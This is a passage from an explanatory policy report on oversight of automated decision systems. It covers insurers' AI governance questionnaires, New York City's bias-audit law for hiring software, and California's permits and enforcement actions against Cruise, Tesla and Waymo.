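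Other commenters wanted an objective definition of the changes a vendor would have to report, or warned that the scheme would duplicate existing rate filings. They also doubted that registration would be voluntary in practice, given the restrictions on using a vendor's products. Commenters again raised uneven protection for trade secrets. The group hoped to have the framework ready for the November meeting, but its adoption was also unconfirmed in early December.

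### Testing what models do

An insurer could answer every question in the supplement truthfully and still treat customers unfairly. In Exhibit C, the insurer describes its tests for accuracy and unfair discrimination, but it chooses the tests and decides what counts as a good result. One company might compare approval rates across racial groups, while another might only confirm that race was not among the model's inputs. Both could report that they had tested for discrimination. Because the exhibits do not collect individual decisions, an examiner cannot use them to check for discrimination.

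Human review is similarly hard to judge from documents. Imsirovic said that when he asks about governance, insurers most consistently tell him a person remains involved, but that he had seen little documentation to support this. He suggested asking for an example in which an employee challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. A reviewer who approves 500 recommendations a day and never rejects one provides little protection. In Exhibit B, an insurer says whether a person is involved but does not have to report how often that person overrules the model.

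A questionnaire can also fail to show that a model works well. Florida's commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, said one health insurer's almost fully automated claims process produced more accurate and better outcomes than its usual process with staff. Most people he had discussed the case with still preferred substantial human involvement. A department could reasonably require a human reviewer to maintain public trust, but it would need figures on outcomes to know how much worse patients fared as a result.

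Complaints offer some evidence of how models affect customers, but they may be getting harder to use. An NAIC official told the same August meeting that regulators had heard about people using AI to write complaints, which can obscure the underlying problem and make the facts harder to verify.

Colorado took a more direct approach in 2021 with an insurance law separate from its later general AI act. The law covers outside consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and social media activity, and any model that uses such data. Insurers may not use either in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. Discrimination is unfair under the law if the data correlate with a protected group and lead to disproportionately bad outcomes for that group, beyond what the difference in insurance risk reasonably explains. This goes further than the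 traditional standard because the regulator looks at results for whole groups as well as individual prices.

Colorado's insurance department has to write separate rules for each type of insurance. Its first rule, for life insurers, took effect in November 2023 and required them to have a governance programme and to document how they test for unfair discrimination. The department extended the governance rules to car and health insurers in October 2025.

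In September 2023 the department also proposed a specific test for life insurers, which would work as follows:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from his or her name and address, since life insurers do not normally record it.
2. It compares approval rates between groups, after allowing for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy. It does the same for premiums.
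3. If a group's approval rate is at least five percentage points lower than that of white applicants, or its premiums are at least 5 percent higher, and the gap is statistically significant, the insurer tests the outside data to find which items contribute to it.

Suppose that, after these adjustments, an insurer approves 91 percent of white applicants and 84 percent of Black applicants. The seven-point gap would require further tests, even if the company had an exemplary AI committee. It would not prove unfair discrimination, because differences in health might explain it, but the examiner could question it and compare it with the gaps at other insurers.

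The method relies on names and addresses, which are poor predictors of any one person's race, and the resulting errors can hide real gaps. The five-point trigger is also somewhat arbitrary, since a four-point gap at a large insurer could affect thousands of people. The law does not cover disparities caused by traditional underwriting factors alone. Colorado had not finalized the test two years after proposing it, which suggests that agreeing on a measure of fairness is much harder than agreeing on a list of governance documents.

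In guidance issued in July 2024, New York asked insurers to check whether their use of outside data or AI disproportionately affects protected groups. It said an insurer that finds such an effect should have a lawful reason for it and look for a less discriminatory alternative.

Other departments are still deciding how closely to oversee insurers' AI. California is asking insurers how they use AI and plans a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The state will also require insurers to assess how AI could affect their long-term finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

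Connecticut, which took part in the NAIC's pilot, has proposed a rule that goes beyond questions about governance. Insurers would have to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI (Rodriguez 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Imsirovic told the NAIC that insurers' agentic systems were mostly at an early pilot stage, so the rule could take effect before such systems routinely pay or deny claims.

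## New York City's audit law for hiring software

The insurance regulators' questionnaires let each insurer choose how to test its models for discrimination. New York City has stricter rules for hiring software. Its Local Law 144 of 2021, one of the first American laws on AI in employment, requires an outside auditor to perform a specified calculation every year and the employer to publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The department spends much of its time on other matters, such as sick leave, unpaid freelancers and deceptive sales practices.

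### What employers have to do

The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. It applies to jobs done at least part of the time at an office in the city, and to remote jobs attached to such an office. Software that sorts CVs at the first stage is covered even if people make the final choice. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers for the public, the law does not cover software that searches for candidates who have not applied.

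An employer that uses a covered tool has three duties:

- Bias audit. No more than a year before the employer uses the tool, an independent auditor must calculate how often it favours people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two.
- Publication. The employer must post a summary on the employment section of its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results.
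- Notice. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

Employers can meet the notice requirement with a general notice on their careers page. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, if one is available. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out, but under DCWP's rules, employers do not have to offer an alternative.

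Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper. At that rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost almost $550,000, enough to worry most employers if they expect DCWP to impose such penalties.

### How a tool escapes the law

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this phrase narrowly. The employer must do at least one of the following:

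1. rely on the tool's output alone
2. give the output more weight than any other criterion
3. use the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

Suppose software scores 2,000 applicants. If a recruiter gives each score the same weight as the applicant's experience, the law does not apply. In practice, the recruiter might open only the 100 applications with the highest scores. The other 1,900 people would then be rejected on their scores alone, and the law should cover the tool. An outsider cannot see which happened. The employer makes the first decision about whether the law applies, as a medical software company does about whether its product is exempt from FDA review, and the rules do not require the employer to report that decision to DCWP.

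Employers can also avoid the law through its definition of machine learning, which covers only tools for which a computer helped choose the inputs and how much each one counts. A formula with weights that personnel staff set by hand is therefore exempt, even if it rejects the same people as a machine-learning model would.

DCWP settled on these definitions after two drafts and two public hearings. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, cites research by Groves and colleagues which found that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool and the omission of age, disability and pregnancy from the audits.

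In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a notice might not use hiring software or might have decided that its software was exempt. They called this "null compliance".

### The impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software selects 40 men and 28 women for interviews, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28, so the women's impact ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

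Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool in this example would have needed to select at least 32 women to reach 0.80. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many workplace discrimination laws, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", and courts do not treat it as the legal standard.

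Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.70 but sets no pass mark. The employer can keep using the tool unchanged unless another law forbids the discrimination. DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Federal law also restricts hiring practices that screen out a group without measuring what the job requires, but the Trump administration is attacking that protection, according to former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

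DCWP's rules include a made-up audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", as an example of how to do an audit. Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 in the example, but the rules do not suggest that the employer must stop using the tool. The ratios are also unstable for small groups. Only 12 Asian women applied and three scored well, so one more high score would have raised their ratio to 0.44.

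For tools that give scores, like this one, the auditor measures the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score. This can hide a large gap near the top. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 are men and 5 are women, women get interviews at one third the rate of men, a ratio of 0.33.

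Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In DCWP's other invented example, a tool that screens CVs, the ratios by sex and by race are all above 0.80. When sex and race are combined, only Native American women fall below 0.80, at 0.789. They are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio. The summary would still have to give their number and selection rate and explain the omission.

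### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, who included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, tried to collect every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because DCWP kept no public collection and employers posted the audits in many places. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, with each audit covering one tool and one type of job.

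About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit report, while more than 98 percent used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. That gap is very wide, even though some of those companies may hire nobody in New York and some tracking software does no scoring. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers had erased their earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address.

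Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80, and all of these low ratios involved race, alone or in combination with sex. Some of the arithmetic was also doubtful. Fifty-four percent of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares each group to the one with the highest selection rate, as the rules require.

The largest problem was missing information about applicants. In 83 percent of the audits, some people's race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors have to leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that every unknown applicant belonged to one group, with the other groups' rates unchanged:

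- lowest possible selection rate = number selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)
- highest possible selection rate = (number selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose an audit finds that a tool selected 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 36 / 150, or 0.24, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.43. The true ratio could be either of these or anything in between, even though the published figure is 0.90.

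By this method, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Many of the reassuring results were still uncertain.

DCWP does not allow auditors to estimate an applicant's race or sex when that information is missing, whereas Colorado proposed that life insurers use names and addresses to fill such gaps. The ban avoids estimation errors, but the calculation then depends on which applicants chose to answer an optional question.

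An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data for a statistically meaningful result. DCWP set no standard for test data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that practice varied widely. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit could measure how the tool treated real applicants. Only 16 percent of the reports used test data.

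Aggregation affected more of them. The rules let several employers share one audit of the same tool if each one contributes its own data or has never used the tool. The data can come from different jobs, and the employers may set different cut-off scores. If a company supplies 200 of the 50,000 records in a shared audit, severe discrimination in its hiring would barely change the published ratio. Gerchick and colleagues thought that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses. The rules may well have allowed this, but readers could not tell how much of the data came from any one company.

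### The comptroller's audit of the city

On 2 December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system ineffective. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the state comptroller's method. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, read DCWP's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's helpline. Seventy-five percent of the test calls never reached DCWP, and an operator told one caller to send the complaint to the employer. Real complaints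 may also have failed to reach DCWP, although the test calls cannot show how many.

DCWP had tried once to check compliance itself, by reviewing the published audits of 32 companies, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. No court or tribunal has ruled on any of them.

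DCWP could also have closed that gap by using resources it already had. Its reviewers did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, with which it had an arrangement for technical help. The choice of companies also limited what either review could find. DCWP took the names from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU, so all 32 companies had at least tried to comply. The sample excluded employers that used a covered tool but published no audit.

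DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The lack of reported violations is weak evidence of compliance, since the department had hardly looked for them. Its point about resources is stronger, because in June 2025 its commissioner had told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) describes an "education-first approach" to employers, with public roundtables and written guidance.

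The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to:

- give the public clearer instructions for complaining, train staff and track each complaint
- consult the technology office and review bias audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year
- interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

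It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It would not commit to investigating all the possible violations the comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some.

### What a complainant has to know

DCWP does get complaints about other matters. Its *Worker Protection Data 2024* lists 2,519 that year, including 1,007 under the law on delivery workers and 763 under a law that protects freelancers. Freelancers know when a client hasn't paid them, whereas rejected job applicants usually get a short email with no explanation.

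DCWP asks anyone complaining about a hiring tool to supply the details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice from the employer, and the suspected violation. To be confident of a violation, the applicant would need to know:

- that software assessed the application, which is hard to discover if the employer gave no notice
- how much weight the employer gave to the result, since this decides whether the law applies
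- whether an independent auditor had tested the tool within the past year.

The applicant may know none of this, even though the employer knows all of it. An employer that skips the audit, the summary and the notice leaves the applicant with less evidence than one that posts a flawed audit. Discrimination is even harder to detect, because a single rejection does not show the selection rate for a group. In *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI* (2026), Sam Levine, who became DCWP's commissioner that year, describes the same imbalance in personalised prices and wages: "The company sees everyone while each of us sees only ourselves."

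More detailed notices would help applicants a little, but only if employers sent them. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to disclose the tool's trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data come from, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

DCWP could avoid the problem by asking a sample of large employers which hiring software they use and how recruiters treat its scores, much as an insurance examiner asks for a list of models. Local Law 144 allows the department to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller also suggested looking for leads in federal discrimination cases and complaints to the FTC, which would identify companies that had never posted an audit.

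### Auditors whom employers pay

Private auditors supply expertise and labor that DCWP lacked. They have statisticians and can work through applicant records for dozens of companies, at no cost to the city. Without the law, there would probably be far fewer published statistics on how hiring tools treat different groups.

The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop or use the tool, or hold a significant financial interest in either company. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. DCWP does not license auditors or keep an approved list. Hospitals also pay their accreditors, but the federal government checks the accreditors' work. New York has no such check on its auditors. Anyone considering licensed private verifiers for the most capable AI models would also have to decide who checks the verifiers.

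Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Clients might avoid publishing failed audits, so readers cannot tell whether the auditor was lenient.

Even honest auditors face limits. They told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let others pick favourable data. They cannot compel a company to hand over records, and they never see employers that decide they are exempt, because those employers do not hire auditors. The law does not require anyone to send audits to DCWP, so the department has to find each report and employ someone who can recognise a bad one. Gerchick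 and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to the regulator, which would publish them together in a standard format.

### How employers and vendors see it

Employers' lawyers tend to emphasise the law's uncertainty. DLA Piper says that whether a tool is covered is "highly fact-specific" and advises companies to list all their hiring software and analyse how staff use each result. It also warns them not to assume that a vendor's audit complies, since DCWP's earlier reviews may have missed defects. Following this advice costs money, and a company that does so may still disagree with DCWP about a borderline tool. In January 2023, the Future of Privacy Forum had asked for clearer audit requirements in a letter reproduced in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

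An employer that complies also has some reason to feel unfairly treated. It may have to publish a low ratio that could attract a lawsuit, even if the ratio reflects a handful of applicants or a real difference in qualifications. A competitor that classifies the same software as exempt publishes nothing. The comptroller's comparison made this worse because it reviewed only companies that had posted audits.

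Multistate employers face different duties elsewhere. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees, but in June it postponed its detailed rules on notices. Connecticut chose disclosure over mandatory audits, although its courts may consider an employer's bias testing in discrimination cases. The Washington Legal Foundation, which publishes legal papers from a business perspective, advises employers not to treat limited enforcement in New York as a sign of low risk.

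Vendors have no legal duty to arrange an audit, but their customers need one. A vendor can commission a single audit using pooled data and offer it to every customer, which is much cheaper than separate audits. It can also use the result in its marketing. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Even a correctly calculated impact ratio cannot support such a broad claim.

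### DCWP in 2026

The department now has a more aggressive commissioner, Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC during the Biden administration. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has also increased DCWP's budget, staff and technical capabilities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more investigations that rely on data, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In a speech the week before an October council hearing on AI, Levine set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

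So far the new capacity has produced results mainly on pay. A new data research division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, and its head told Law360 in *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* that the division would strengthen wage enforcement. No fine under Local Law 144 had become public by early December 2026. The department also has not shown publicly how far it has carried out its promises to the comptroller.

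New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A separate bill would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP, with its own online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The portal would stop complaints from getting lost at 311, but it would do little for applicants who never learn that software rejected them, unless the office also looked for employers that had published nothing.

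## California's permits for driverless cars

A company needs permission from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run a car without a driver in the state. The DMV, which also gives people their driving tests, can withdraw that permission the same day. In New York City, by contrast, an employer can start using hiring software without asking anyone, and the city may never find out.

### From licensing drivers to licensing software

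The federal government has traditionally set standards for cars while states license drivers, but this division works less well when software does the driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the federal standards, does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA acts mainly after cars are on the road, by investigating defects, seeking recalls and, since 2021, requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

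California's legislature allowed companies to test self-driving cars in 2012. The DMV issued rules for tests with a human driver in 2014 and for driverless cars in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. There are three permits:

- Testing with a driver. A trained employee sits behind the wheel, ready to take over.
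- Driverless testing. The seat is empty, and staff stay in contact with the car remotely.
- Deployment. The company can offer the car to the public.

By June 2026, 36 companies held the first permit, six had received the second and three had received the third for cars with no human driver. An applicant has to define its cars' operational design domain, meaning where and in what conditions they are designed to drive. The DMV issues a deployment permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV relied on the company to certify that its cars could obey traffic law.

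Those rules also required companies testing cars to report crashes and, each year, how far their cars had driven and how often the software had disengaged, meaning it failed or a person had to take over. Neither duty applied once a company moved to a deployment permit, when its cars were carrying the most people. In practice, the DMV still received crash reports from these companies, and the federal reporting rule covered them too.

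The first suspension under these permits showed how state and federal regulators could complement each other. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly suspended the company's driverless permit. NHTSA then traced the crash to tiny rounding errors, which had caused the software to register the car as being in the wrong place and shut down. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai fixed the code and recalled three vehicles.

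### A second permit for passengers

A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and other hired cars. The DMV decides whether the car can drive safely, while the CPUC reviews the company's passenger safety plan. The plan covers matters such as how riders identify the right car and reach a person for help, and what the company does if someone outside the car threatens them.

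The split between the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) can leave an objector with no agency to consider the objection. When Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sought to expand in 2026, San Diego's transit agency warned that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys and asked for local control. CPUC staff ruled both points out of scope in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), saying that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a policy question for a separate proceeding. But the DMV had approved the expansion two months before Waymo applied to the CPUC.

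### Cruise

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit. It judged that too drastic and instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

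On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard but hit them and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. The Drive's *California suspends Cruise robotaxi operations over risk to public safety* reports that the car travelled another 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met the DMV and the Highway Patrol the next day. In its suspension order, the California DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained it had shown the full video, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*.

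Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but that internet problems had probably interfered, and that the employees had not described the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that staff had intended to deceive anyone. Even on this account, officials investigating a serious injury depended on a video call with the company to learn about the dragging, the most important fact.

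The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, eleven days after it received the full video. Other authorities took longer to act. The DMV's suspension took effect immediately and had no end date, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The DMV did not have to win a hearing first. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days.

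| Authority | Date | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended both driverless permits |
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and closer monitoring |
| U.S. Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |

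The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. The loss of the permits, which Cruise never regained, mattered far more. In December 2024 GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed to that decision by leaving Cruise far behind Waymo, but it was not the only cause.

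### Tesla and the word "Autopilot"

The DMV was much slower when it objected to Tesla's advertising. Tesla sold driver assistance under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although a person had to supervise the car at all times. The department filed its first accusations in July 2022 and, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, amended them in November 2023.

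An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in 2025 and concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla stopped using the name, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licence.

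The DMV's case against Tesla took about three and a half years, while Cruise was suspended 22 days after its crash. Much of the difference is procedural. The DMV has an emergency power over driverless permits that lets it stop a dangerous practice before hearing the company's objections. It used its ordinary disciplinary process against Tesla, with formal accusations, a hearing, a judge's proposed decision and then the DMV's own decision, and Tesla kept selling cars throughout. Tesla also contested the case, arguing that the state was restricting its free speech and had known about the names for years.

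Some of that delay is reasonable, since whether a product name misleads buyers is a matter of judgement, and suspending a carmaker's licence could hurt workers and customers who had done nothing wrong. But Tesla had used the name for about a decade before dropping it in California.

Whether a ride service needs autonomous permits also depends on the definition of a driverless car. Tesla could carry passengers without the autonomous permits that Waymo needed because a person sat in the driver's seat. In The Rideshare Guy's *The Driverless Digest*, the CPUC official Pat Tsen discusses why the commission did not treat Tesla's service as autonomous.

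### The rules of April 2026

The Cruise case had shown that the DMV needed a measure between a request and a complete ban. On 28 April 2026, the department adopted rules that let it reduce a company's fleet, hours, speed or area of operation, exclude certain roads or weather, or require a person in the car again. The company can have a restriction lifted by providing data showing that it has fixed the problem.

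The rules also require companies to move through the permits in order. Utah uses a staged approach for AI prescribing too. Each stage requires 50,000 test miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. For the first time, companies can get permits for trucks over 10,000 pounds.

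The DMV has replaced disengagement reports with data on system failures, hard braking and cars that stop in traffic and need a person to move them. It had previously learned of these stoppages from the news and social media. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Companies now must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's electronic message.

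Police can also report traffic violations by driverless cars, which had been awkward to handle with no driver to ticket. If an officer sees a driverless car run a red light, for example, the officer writes a notice of noncompliance and leaves it with the car's registration papers. The notice records the alleged violation, the place and time, and confirmation that the software was driving. The company then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the violation as a clear danger. The DMV can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, steering and braking.

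The DMV depends on the company for these notices too, because police do not have to send it a copy. According to the California State Assembly briefing, it is unclear how an officer could check that a notice had arrived, and the notice carries no set penalty. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving safety, said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large company anyway, and that what matters is what happens next. A count of violations could be useful if it were complete and the DMV used it to decide on restrictions.

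A later law, SB 1246, allows larger fines. From 2028, local authorities can seek up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

Within months, the DMV used its power to restrict Waymo's operations. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025, paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and recalled its software in June. It resumed the rides in July, saying it had improved the software (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

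On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo and Cruise both withdrew more widely than California could have ordered, since the state had no authority over their cars elsewhere.

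The DMV acted in six days, compared with 22 in the Cruise case, and Waymo's cars could keep running on ordinary streets. Officials also needed to rely less on the company for evidence, because other people were present at both incidents and a video of the second had spread online. The earlier restriction is less reassuring, because Waymo returned to freeways after a software fix that did not work well enough.

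### Texas

Texas allowed driverless cars for years without a state permit of this kind. A new law, Senate Bill 2807, took effect in September 2025, and companies have needed an authorisation for commercial service since 28 May 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Fox 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists the requirements: vehicles must obey traffic law, carry a recording device, use a driving system that complies with federal law, and be able to reach a safe condition if that system fails.

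| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Before commercial service | Three stages of permit, minimum test miles and a safety case | One authorisation, with no minimum test miles |
| Traffic violations | Notice to the company, which forwards it to the DMV; no set penalty | Traffic citation to the company that holds the authorisation |
| Threshold for action | Unreasonable risk to public safety | Risk of serious injury or death, for complaints |

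Texas began taking public complaints online in June, but The Dallas Express reports that its motor vehicle department is unlikely to act on complaints below the threshold. Blocking a bus lane for an hour would probably not meet it. Texas is stricter on ordinary violations, because the company gets the ticket, as a human driver would. Its system takes companies less time at the start but relies more on the state noticing danger later.

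### Whether permits delay safer cars

Companies argue that slow permits lead to more deaths if their cars crash less than human drivers do. Waymo says its driverless cars have had 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

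Waymo took part in both analyses, and any comparison depends on matching its trips with human driving on similar roads. Still, the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. There is less evidence on deaths because they are rare. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, fewer than one death would be expected if humans had driven the 61.5 million miles that Waymo covered in California from 2023 to September 2025.

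The record also covers only one company, Waymo. Cruise used similar technology under the same permits, and Waymo's results are weak evidence about how the next applicant will perform. Crash rates also leave out cases where a car blocks an ambulance or enters a construction zone without hitting anyone. The DMV can use its permits to deal with those dangers before someone is hurt, and to treat a careful company differently from a careless one.

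The complaint about delay is more persuasive when applied to the CPUC. Its dates for Waymo's applications allow a rough comparison:

| Waymo's application | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless service, San Francisco area | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and nearby areas | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
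| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

In the last case, the CPUC waited three months before asking Waymo for more information about unaccompanied children and major disruptions. Waymo replied two weeks later, and approval took another three months although nobody protested against the new material. The questions were sensible, particularly after the San Francisco power cut, but the CPUC could have asked them in February.

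Some of the paperwork has little to do with safety. Zoox, whose vehicle has no windscreen wipers or rear-view mirrors because it has no driver, had to seek an exemption from an inspection designed for ordinary cars. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal by one of the CPUC's commissioners, would end the need for that exemption and let staff approve several other routine ones. Waymo and Volkswagen had asked for staff approval. Changes like these would save companies time without weakening the DMV's power to take a dangerous car off the road.

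## Licensing rules applied to lawyers and therapy chatbots

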